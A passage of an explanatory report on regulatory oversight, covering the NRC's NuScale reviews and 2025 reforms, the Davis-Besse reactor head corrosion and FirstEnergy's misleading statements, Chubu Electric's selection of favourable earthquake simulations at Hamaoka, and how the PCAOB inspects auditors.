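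The second review was lighter in other respects. It concentrated on differences from the certified design. An outside panel had reviewed the original risk assessment, but NuScale assessed the new one itself and the staff checked a sample of this self-assessment, according to NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*. NRC guidance allows this for a design nobody has built. NuScale also replaced parts of its loss-of-coolant method with parts the staff called less conservative and more realistic.

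Another internal dissent concerned whether the rules should class a backup power system as essential to safety. While the agency was still considering the dissent, NRC manager Michelle Sampson told the committee that she didn't expect the outcome to affect the design.

### Faster reviews under the 2025 order

Six days before the NRC approved the larger version, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which prompted the agency's rewrite of its rules. According to the State of Oklahoma's summary, *Executive Order 14300*, the order gives the NRC 18 months to decide whether a company may build and operate a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. It also requires the NRC to cut staff, reduce its advisory committee to the legal minimum, and have the committee concentrate on novel issues.

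The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) that the agency should weigh safety against the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the NRC had issued a construction permit for TerraPower's Natrium plant and renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in under a year. It had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. Ho Nieh, who had signed the staff's reply to the committee in 2020, was by then the NRC's chairman. He told Power Magazine, "We are not rushing our work," and said that staff had spent more than a decade developing much of the technical basis for the rules. He admitted that some rules would miss the order's deadline.

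Critics worry about the NRC's independence and expertise. Former chairman Stephen Burns objected to White House intrusion, as E&E News reported in *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*. Senator Ed Markey said the NRC could not maintain safety oversight after losing so many specialists. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that doing more work with fewer resources was "an unsustainable dynamic", as Energy Central reported. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted an unprecedented number of senior staff vacancies in 2025, though the NRC had filled significant leadership posts by early 2026. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster and more consistent licensing but warns against losing public confidence in independent, expert oversight.

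NuScale's first review gives some idea of what a deadline could cut short. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, so an 18-month deadline would have fallen in September 2018, well over a year before the committee's meetings on diluted water in the downcomer. NuScale took 18 months just to give its final answer to the staff's boron question. This comparison is a little unfair, because everyone would have worked to a different timetable under a deadline, and NuScale might have submitted a more complete design. The review of the larger version also suggests that reviews can be quick when the staff already know the reactor. They accepted its loss-of-coolant method for detailed review in July 2023, 22 months before the approval.

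It is not yet clear whether the staff are running fewer confirmatory calculations. The rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in April on reusing government test data could make some of these calculations more independent, because the applicant would no longer supply all the experiments. But the NRC will still need people who can build a second model and recognise when something is missing from both.

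## Davis-Besse: inspection rights and inaccurate statements at an operating reactor

The NRC's computer codes can't show whether an ageing plant still matches its design, so the agency stations inspectors at every operating reactor. At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, acid ate into the steel lid of the reactor vessel for at least four years while NRC inspectors worked on the site. The operator, FirstEnergy, found the hole in March 2002, a few weeks after a shutdown that it had persuaded the NRC to postpone.

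### The NRC's powers over a running plant

A nuclear plant typically has two resident inspectors (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The operator must give them a rent-free private office on site. The federal inspection rule, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), entitles the NRC to inspect records, premises and activities related to the licence. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to regular employees' access, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

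Two inspectors can't examine a whole power station. Plant staff write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, so the inspectors concentrate on the equipment the NRC considers most important to safety.

For much of the rest, the NRC relies on what operators tell it. The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), the rule at 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information operators submit and the records they must keep to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An operator must also tell the NRC within two working days about anything it has identified as having significant implications for public safety. An operator that fails to recognise the significance of a warning sign does not breach this second duty.

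When GAO examined the case in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC could fine an operator up to $120,000 per violation per day. It considered fines mainly for violations that were wilful, could obstruct its work or had actual safety consequences. It could also suspend a licence or order a shutdown, but in 28 years it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep. Lying to a federal agency is also a crime.

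### The bulletin and FirstEnergy's reply

The lid, or vessel head, is a steel cap 18 feet across and about 6 inches thick. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through it so that machinery above can move the control rods. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack can make a nozzle snap off, and the pressure inside the vessel would then eject it, letting coolant escape. Lengthwise cracks are less likely to break a nozzle, but they can let coolant leak.

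In August 2001 the NRC sent operators a bulletin about the cracks. Twelve reactors either had cracked nozzles already or closely resembled Oconee's. The NRC asked their operators to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Ten reactors met the deadline. The operator of D.C. Cook 2 proposed mid-January. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until April 2002, after a refuelling shutdown planned for 31 March, and argued that the vessel would meet the NRC's requirements until then.

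FirstEnergy's case depended partly on its past inspections, which had been much less thorough than the NRC needed. The company's staff looked at the head through 5-by-7-inch openings in the surrounding structure, and old boric acid deposits from leaking coolant covered some of what they needed to see. They had not recently examined all the nozzles.

### A shutdown order that the NRC never issued

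NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel. But the staff believed they needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and getting that proof required shutting the reactor down for an inspection.

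They therefore drafted an order on a different ground, that the plant might be in a hazardous condition, and sent it to the NRC's commissioners on 21 November. About a week later they asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to refuel by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler (598°F instead of 605°F) and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days.

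One NRC official called the measures "window dressing" because seven weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly slow a crack. NRC staff did think an operator dedicated to emergency cooling would reduce the risk. They later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

The staff also calculated the risk of waiting. They estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant, and took from FirstEnergy a 1 in 370 chance that this would damage the core:

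1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 per year.

This roughly doubled the plant's estimated risk of core damage. For the seven-week delay, the NRC put the added risk at 1 in 200,000, although scaling down the annual figure gives about 1 in 140,000. Both are at least ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million that NRC guidance suggested for relaxing a plant's operating rules. Agency officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. They also disputed using the 1 in 200,000 figure, but it appears in the explanation they sent FirstEnergy a year later.

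### The hole in the reactor head

After the shutdown, FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles. It discovered the cavity by chance while repairing one of the nozzles, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. The cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel.

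Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressurised water. GAO gives its thickness as three-sixteenths of an inch (4.8 mm), while Nuclear Engineering International puts it at 6.35 mm. The lining was not meant to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant. If the backup safety systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but cautioned that it knew little about how fast the corrosion and cracks were growing.

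### What the company and the inspectors had seen

FirstEnergy calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit on leaks of unknown origin. Operators could not measure leakage precisely enough to pick out so small a leak, but there were other signs of it in the building.

| Sign | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of unknown origin | About 0.06 gallons a minute or less | Up to 0.8 in 1998; 0.15 to 0.25 after the repair of a faulty valve in 1999 |
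| Cleaning boric acid from the air coolers | Seldom | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | Changed monthly | Clogged hundreds of times, 1998–2002 |

The filters also collected rust, which suggested that acid was attacking carbon steel somewhere. FirstEnergy tried to trace the source but also made cleaning the coolers routine. NRC inspectors knew about all of these signs. Their 1999 reports noted the rust and described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel".

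The clearest evidence came during refuelling in 2000. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head. The inspector didn't remember them, but said he would not have considered them important and would have expected the company to clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy's work orders and later reports indicated that it had done so, but its staff had left some of the acid in place because the restart schedule limited how long they could work on it. The company had also put off enlarging the inspection openings for more than a decade, mainly because of cost.

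The inspectors relied on a false record of the cleaning. They had access to the reactor head and could have checked the record by looking, but they didn't know enough about boric acid to see why the cleaning mattered. The NRC had warned operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988, yet the regional inspector who oversaw the company's head inspection in 2000 had not heard of the warnings.

The NRC had also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it scrutinised the company less. Vacancies reduced inspection hours further. In 2000 the agency dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes because inspectors, busy with higher priorities, had rarely used it. That year it also began leaving problems it considered minor out of its reports, including leaks below the limit.

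### Did the NRC put cost before safety?

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a desire to save FirstEnergy money had driven the delay "in large part". The inspector general also accused the NRC of informally requiring absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The head of the agency's reactor office had told investigators that he never meant to issue the order, because he had no legal basis for it.

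In *Report on NRC’s Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003), NRC chairman Richard Meserve responded to five findings on behalf of all the commissioners. They called four unjustified and accepted the fifth only in part, agreeing that the staff should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's measures. Meserve wrote that the staff had considered cost only after agreeing unanimously that a short delay raised no significant safety concern. He said the bulletin had always allowed an operator to justify a later date, and the order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. He added that no senior official remembered the head of the reactor office doubting the order's legal basis.

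Meserve also pointed out that the cracks were of the size and type the staff had predicted, and that nobody had known about the corrosion. He argued that it was unfair to judge a decision about cracks by a hole discovered later.

The hindsight argument is only partly convincing. The staff could not have known about this hole, but in an internal memo in 1994 the NRC had recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. It treated the danger as remote because some analyses suggested that the head would stay strong enough for at least six to nine years. By 2001 the staff thought Davis-Besse was probably leaking, but they didn't know how long it had been doing so. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, concluded that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion.

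GAO could not settle the argument over cost because it found no record of the meeting at which the NRC made its decision, and nothing in the files to support or refute the inspector general's claim. It found that some staff had been uneasy about the delay, but that none had told managers a nozzle was likely to break off.

The NRC's lessons-learned task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002. Several concerned pressures on the operator. The task force wanted inspectors to assess how restart schedules affected the work done during a shutdown, and how deferred modifications and long-unresolved problems affected safety. It also asked the NRC to review how companies weigh economic factors when deciding on repairs. Senior NRC managers rejected that recommendation and one other, saying existing procedures already covered them.

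### Penalties for the company and its staff

In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest yet. In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a case as long as the company keeps to the terms. The subsidiary accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the reactor running past 2001. The two penalties came to about a twentieth of the $640 million the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy in repairs, other plant spending and replacement electricity.

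Prosecutors also charged two FirstEnergy engineers, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor, Rodney Cook. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008 of deceiving the NRC, and both received probation. Cook was acquitted. The NRC had separately barred Geisen from nuclear work for five years. He challenged the ban before the agency's own judges, and his lawyer sought an unredacted copy of the NRC's investigation report (McAleer, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Geisen's Motion to Compel*). In 2009 the judges overturned the ban because the NRC's staff had not proved that Geisen knew the statements were false.

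### Changes to inspection

The NRC required operators to examine vessel heads more extensively and trained its inspectors to recognise the signs of boric acid corrosion. Before letting Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, it made FirstEnergy agree to five years of annual independent assessments of its safety culture, meaning the priority its staff and managers gave to safety. The agency also conceded that its own work during the 2000 refuelling had shown an "institutional failure", a phrase its inspector general repeated in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004).

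By March 2004 the NRC had carried out 21 of the task force's recommendations and had scheduled some of the rest for 2005 or later. GAO thought severe corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely to happen again soon, but it was less confident that the NRC would catch a different problem. The NRC still had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, no good way of noticing that an operator's attitude to safety was getting worse, and no system for checking whether its reforms worked.

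The NRC replied that its guidance on shutdowns was sufficient, and that monitoring an operator's internal workings for early signs of trouble would amount to managing the plant. It also complained that GAO had ignored how heavily the agency must rely on operators' duty to provide complete and accurate information. GAO answered that the NRC should not rely too much on that duty. In 2006 the NRC did add safety culture to its oversight programme.

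In 2026 NRC officials proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40% without reducing the work of resident inspectors (Nilsen, March 2026). One senior official, Jeremy Groom, argued that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning find few problems because operators now handle these areas well. That may be true, but under the rating system the NRC introduced in 2000, Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best possible, until FirstEnergy found the hole. By September the NRC had "rebaselined" its oversight of reactors, according to a letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The committee asked the agency to justify each requirement it had significantly changed or removed.

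## Hamaoka: selected earthquake data that passed regulatory review

Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, ran large numbers of earthquake simulations, picked results that suited it, and told Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, that it had followed a neutral rule. The NRA broadly accepted the resulting figure in September 2023, after about nine years of review. It learned of the selection in February 2025, when someone reported it. An inspector could have checked the false cleaning record at Davis-Besse by looking at the reactor head, but could not have checked Hamaoka's simulated earthquakes by physical inspection.

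Hamaoka is in the area where Japan expects a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Chubu Electric shut the plant down at the government's request after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It applied for a safety review of reactor 4 in February 2014 and of reactor 3 in June 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

### How a plant's design earthquake is set

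A Japanese nuclear plant must withstand its "standard ground motion", which Nuclear Engineering International defines as the maximum potential shaking from an earthquake. A lower figure can make reinforcement cheaper and shorten construction, as Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) points out.

*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) describes two common ways to estimate earthquake shaking. The simpler one treats the earthquake as coming from a single point and uses a formula, based on past earthquakes, for how shaking weakens with distance. The second treats the fault as a surface that breaks bit by bit. Chubu Electric manipulated results from the second method.

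In its version, a computer simulates a large earthquake by combining many small ones. Random numbers fill in details that nobody can know beforehand, such as where in each patch of the fault the shaking starts, so the same fault produces a different pattern of shaking, or wave, each time the random numbers change.

Chubu Electric needed one wave to represent each of 225 cases. A case was a set of assumptions about an earthquake, such as the angle of the fault, the point where it starts to break and how fast the break spreads. The company told the NRA that for each case it made 20 waves with different random numbers, averaged them, and chose the wave closest to the average. It compared the waves by their response spectra, which show how strongly a wave would shake structures that sway at different speeds.

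Kamisawa considers this rule crude even when a company follows it. Following it means using a mid-strength wave, so many waves from the same fault will be stronger. Much of the safety margin has to come from pessimistic assumptions about the fault, and a company that picks a mild wave reduces that margin.

### Choosing the wave first

Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), an interim report to the government and the NRA, describes what the company's staff had actually done. By about 2012 they were making many sets of 20 waves, for example 100 sets, and choosing the set whose representative wave they preferred.

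In 2018 they went further. That May, the NRA told Chubu Electric to assess a fault called A-17, which lay close to the plant and would break towards it. The NRA also told the company to assume that earthquakes could begin nearer the surface, and the company changed the minimum depth from 8 km to 5 km. Both changes made the assumed earthquake more severe, and the old method no longer produced a representative that the staff considered suitable.

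They therefore put every wave into a spreadsheet (2,000 in the company's example) and kept those that stayed under a design curve based on the simpler method. They picked one of these as the representative, then chose 19 other waves so that it would be the closest of the 20 to their average. For some earthquakes involving two faults at once, they accepted waves up to about 1.1 times the curve and cleared their choice with the engineers who designed the plant's equipment and buildings.

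The NRA later found that the company had picked from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. Jiji Press reports that the company had asked a contractor to select the favourable ones.

Chubu Electric tried to count the affected cases from the contractor's reports.

| What the contractor's reports show | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff chose among many sets of 20 | 105 |
| Staff chose the wave first | 3 |
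| Staff reused the random numbers from a related case | 40 |
| Unclear | 77 |
| Total | 225 |

Employees told the company's lawyers that they had chosen the wave first in 80 cases, far more than the three visible in the documents. The company said it reused random numbers to keep related cases consistent, but reusing them could also carry a favourable choice from one case to the next.

In September 2026, an external committee of lawyers reached a harsher conclusion, finding improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). There were too few records to judge the other 17, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

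It is less clear how much the selection lowered the plant's design earthquake. The NRA had accepted a figure of 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration; gravity is about 980 gal). Chubu Electric said in March 2026 that it had not yet established what a proper calculation would give. Kamisawa notes that the strongest motion the company presented for the A-17 fault alone reached 1,115 gal, and guesses that staff chose waves to avoid going far above 1,200.

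### Why the 20 waves looked right

A simplified example shows how this could get past a careful reviewer. Suppose one number describes each wave's strength, and a fault model produces waves averaging 1,000 gal with a standard deviation of 150. If an analyst makes 20 waves at random, their average will fall between about 935 and 1,065 gal 95% of the time, and the representative wave will be close to that average. An analyst who makes 100 such sets and keeps the one with the lowest average can get the representative wave down to a little over 900 gal.

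Choosing the waves one by one works much better. Among 1,000 waves, about 230 fall between 700 and 900 gal. The analyst picks one at 800 as the representative, then finds 19 more in that range that average 800. The reviewer recalculates the average, gets 800, and confirms that the representative is the nearest wave. Every wave came from the approved model, so rerunning any of them would also reproduce the same result. The reviewer might notice that the 20 waves are unusually close together, but an analyst with 30,000 candidates could find 20 with a normal spread.

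A regulator could detect the trick from a list of every wave the analyst made, because their average would be 1,000. It could also detect it by running its own calculation, as the NRC did for NuScale, since 20 new random waves would almost never average as little as 800. The company could also have agreed in advance which random numbers it would use. Its rule fixed how to choose among 20 waves but not which 20 to make. This left it as much freedom as the drug company that measures ten symptoms and reports one.

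At Hamaoka, many records that would have been useful did not exist. The contractor left the rejected waves out of its reports. Chubu Electric gave the contractor detailed instructions in meetings and emails, without a written specification, and the few employees who reviewed the choices didn't write down their reasons. But the contractor noted in some reports that staff had swapped waves. The NRA asked to see the originals in October 2025, two years after it had accepted the ground motion.

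### From the informant's report to disclosure

The informant used a reporting system set up under Japan's nuclear reactor law. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept this inquiry confidential to protect the informant and give itself time to investigate, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026).

The NRA contacted Chubu Electric on 15 May 2025. After the first meeting, the company's president was told that the matter was technical and that staff could explain it. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the contracts and the contractor's original reports. Within four weeks, the department responsible told the company's compliance office that the reports showed a choice among many sets of earthquake data, and that it had no reasonable explanation. The NRA had held 21 meetings on the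 plant's ground motion between 2015 and 2023 without discovering this.

Chubu Electric confessed to the NRA on 18 December, and the NRA halted its review. The company told the public on 5 January 2026. The head of its nuclear division acknowledged that staff had probably wanted to keep the ground motion small, according to Jiji Press's *浜岡原発、想定地震を過小評価か*.

### Records rewritten during the inquiry

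The NRA began an on-site inspection on 26 January. On 1 July its secretariat reported that Chubu Electric had rewritten data after the NRA began questioning it in May 2025. The changes affected 69 of the 225 sets. "We suspect there was a cover-up," said the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, who also said he sensed malicious intent.

The NRA inspected the company more than eight months after first contacting it. FDA inspectors worry about this kind of delay in remote checks. The NRA had a reason to move cautiously, because a sudden search of the earthquake files might have shown the company that someone had informed on it. But after the first contact, the staff under suspicion knew which files mattered. The NRA could have reduced the risk of tampering by securing the contractor's reports at the start, since a company can rewrite its own files more easily than someone else's.

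### Ignored warnings and pressure to restart

Some employees had objected long before the NRA heard about the problem. In August 2018, people in the nuclear civil engineering department complained that the documents for the NRA didn't explain how staff chose the representative waves. Five months later the company told the NRA that it used the 20-wave rule, which it wasn't following. Colleagues kept questioning the practice and asking for the documents to describe what staff actually did, but the company never corrected the documents. World Nuclear News reports that senior management also dismissed whistleblowers' concerns about falsification in 2019 and 2021.

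Chubu Electric added an internal check in June 2018, after the NRA complained that its documents kept leaving out necessary evidence. Experienced specialists from outside the earthquake team examined the documents before submission. But no rule required the person who approved a document to make sure that anyone had dealt with the specialists' comments. The department's quality-assurance staff also failed to object that the ground-motion work lacked the detailed plan that the company's own procedures required.

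The committee did not directly link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairman, Satoru Katsuno, to the manipulation. But it found that top management had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team seeking the permit because the review was taking so long, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). This may have pushed staff into wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn* reports that the committee also found the company dismissed criticism because of its "own sense of justice". Staff who think a regulator is being unreasonable may not see choosing favourable data as dishonest, especially when each wave is a genuine result.

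*浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (若杉, 2026), a software engineer's blog post about the full report, lists the causes the committee identified besides the company's culture. They include work so specialised that the usual controls failed, managers who didn't understand the review, and a system in which misconduct was unlikely to come to light.

### Withdrawal and penalties

Chubu Electric published the committee's report on 14 September 2026 and announced the same day that it would withdraw both applications. Hayashi and Katsuno resigned at the end of the month. The NRA's secretariat said that no operator had previously withdrawn an application because of its own fraud, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*. An official said that "the content of Chubu Electric's application can't be trusted." The company plans to reapply, but the new review would start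 from scratch.

On 6 November, the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations and submit a plan to prevent further misconduct. By then the company had also admitted other problems, including falsified documents about the decommissioning of Hamaoka's two oldest reactors, as The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reports.

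The company submitted its plan on 26 November and disciplined seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked Katsuno, who was president at the time of the misconduct, to return half of six months' pay voluntarily. A former head of the civil engineering department is to return half of two years' salary. Hayashi received no punishment because the company had not confirmed any direct involvement. Losing more than a decade of work on the review is probably a much greater penalty for Chubu Electric than any of these.

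### The NRA's defence of its review

In January 2026 the NRA had no plans to check whether other operators had done the same thing. *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026), a statement by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group critical of nuclear power, describes a meeting at which the NRA explained why. The NRA said that operators bear the main responsibility for safety, that it works on the principle of "trust, but verify", and that its inspections had found no decline in safety culture at other companies.

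CNIC replied that the NRA hadn't noticed any decline at Chubu Electric either until an informant came forward. This objection is strong because inspections that missed the problem at one company offer little reassurance about the others. When Chubu Electric withdrew, its two reactors were among 17 at various stages of the restart review.

The group wants the NRA to demand primary data instead of processed results, publish the data, and make companies keep a traceable record of each calculation, naming the people who did it. Kamisawa likewise argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company produced them. These proposals would have helped only if the primary data included the rejected waves, because the 20 waves the company submitted were genuine results.

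The NRA made more progress at Hamaoka once it asked for the contractor's original reports, and it could ask other operators for the same kind of reports without waiting for an informant. Comparing documents could still miss a hidden choice. Chubu Electric compared about 44,000 pages of reactor 4's review documents with the underlying technical reports, leaving the ground-motion estimates for later. It found no similar cases, but acknowledged that this kind of search can't detect misconduct that the technical reports don't show.

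## How auditors check company accounts, and how the PCAOB checks auditors

Japan's nuclear regulator reviewed Chubu Electric's calculations itself, whereas in finance, private accounting firms check companies' accounts first and the PCAOB then inspects a sample of their audits. Its inspectors judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, without redoing the audit. In 2025 they found serious faults in 8% of the audits they picked at the four largest US firms, down from 20% a year earlier. It is unclear whether the audits improved or the PCAOB became more lenient.

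### How an audit works

The auditor starts by working out where the accounts management has prepared are most likely to be wrong, whether through error or fraud. A bank balance is easy to check, but the value of a business the company has just bought depends on forecasts, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a reason to make those forecasts optimistic.

The auditor also sets materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reasonable investor. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $5 million for a company that earns $100 million. Auditors use a lower threshold when they test individual accounts, because three errors of $2 million can add up to a material one.

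Next, the auditor tests the company's controls, the procedures it uses to catch its own mistakes. For example, a manager might compare the prices on invoices with the price list. To test this control, the auditor has to find out what the manager did. If a control worked all year, the auditor can check fewer individual transactions. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) describes a consumer company whose staff reviewed the budgets behind its sales incentives. Ernst & Young chose to test this review but didn't evaluate how the staff decided whether the budgets were reasonable, even though it had identified a risk of fraud in the company's revenue.

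The auditor then compares a sample of transactions with documents such as contracts and delivery notes. If 5% of a company's invoices are wrong, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no wrong invoices (0.95²⁵), while a sample of 60 has only a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰). The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) criticised Deloitte for using too small a sample to test revenue at one of a client's business units.

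Some of the evidence should come from outside the company. The auditor asks the company's bank how much is in its account and its customers what they owe, and they reply directly to the auditor. This is like comparing a technician's log with the plant's electricity records. The safeguard can fail, as it did at the German payments company Wirecard.

Outsiders can't confirm a prediction. The PCAOB's (2026) report on PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) describes an energy company whose accounts depended on how much oil and gas its wells would produce. PwC questioned the company's specialists and tested past production, but didn't do enough to check some of the specialists' assumptions about the future. The bank that expected its losses to stay at 2% could have passed a similar audit.

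Finally, the auditor signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects. At larger companies, it also gives an opinion on the controls. The auditor promises "reasonable assurance", a high standard but not a guarantee.

### Who hires and pays the auditor

Companies pay for their own audits, and before 2002 their managers often chose the auditor too. Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in partnerships outside its accounts, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it upset Enron's managers. At the time, accounting firms largely regulated themselves by reviewing one another's work.

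The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made an audit committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It barred auditors from selling bookkeeping and many other services to the companies they audit, and it required the lead partner to hand over each client after five years. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, so inspectors are less likely to face the missing records that hampered the inquiry at Hamaoka. The PCAOB took over checking the auditors of listed companies.

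The audit committee has less reason than management to want a lenient auditor, but the company still pays the auditor. Auditors can also have financial ties to their clients. EY told the inspectors that over 12 months it had found 105 apparent breaches of the independence rules, involving 62 companies, or about 4% of its listed audit clients. Of these breaches, 73 concerned investments in audit clients, and 36 of those involved a member of an audit team. EY decided that none of the breaches had impaired its objectivity in the audits it led. The inspectors found no breaches themselves, so the public knows about these only because EY looked for and reported them.

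### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. In 2025 it examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, as Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

At each of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), inspectors reviewed 64 audits. They chose 48 mainly because they thought the accounts had a higher risk of being wrong, and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study current concerns, such as audit work sent to offshore service centres. Random selection makes it harder for a firm to prepare, unless the firm gets the list of selected audits in advance, as KPMG once did. Within each audit, inspectors generally focus on the most complex or risky areas, such as revenue.

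The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record what it tested and found. They describe possible faults on comment forms, and the firm replies in writing. The firm then has 30 days to challenge the draft report. After the PCAOB issues the final report, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the findings before they become public. In 2026 the PCAOB updated one published report because of the SEC's decision in such a review.

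Part I of the report describes faults in particular audits. It identifies each company only by a letter and an industry, so investors can't tell whether they own shares in it. Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's quality control, which is its system for making sure staff follow the standards. The PCAOB keeps these criticisms private if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. On 1 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published more of two earlier reports because the criticisms hadn't been resolved to its satisfaction in that time. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to improve, but investors don't learn about the weaknesses in the meantime.

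The reports also come late. The 2025 inspections mostly covered accounts for 2024, and the PCAOB (2026) released its reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026.

### What a Part I.A deficiency shows

A Part I.A deficiency means that inspectors believe the auditor signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence. The accounts may still be right. For example, one technology company had recorded no tax on some foreign earnings because it said it would keep the money invested abroad indefinitely. EY asked management about these plans but did nothing else to check that they were real.

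PCAOB inspectors often can't detect the fraud either. They have the auditor's papers and the company's public filings, but no direct access to the company's management or books. An FDA inspector, by contrast, can compare a trial result with the patient's chart. A good forgery in the audit file could therefore deceive both the auditor and the inspector. Exposing the fraud may take someone inside the company, which is one reason the SEC pays informants.

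Inspections sometimes lead companies to correct their accounts. At least three of the 50 Big Four audits with Part I.A deficiencies in 2024 led to corrected figures. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the profession's view, stresses that this is rare. It counts one restatement (a formal correction of published accounts) among the 312 audits inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025.

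That restatement appears to have come from a PwC client that had wrongly classified its convertible debt as long-term. The PCAOB describes the correction as unrelated to its review, so the inspections may not have led to any restatements that year. This is weak evidence that the accounts were right, because inspectors who can't see a company's books would seldom force it to restate them, even if they were wrong. An audit with no Part I.A deficiency could also have faults in the parts that nobody inspected.

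### Deficiency rates

The figures for individual firms below come from the PCAOB's reports and from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
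| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four together** | **59 of 230 (26%)** | **50 of 255 (20%)** | **20 of 256 (8%)** |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
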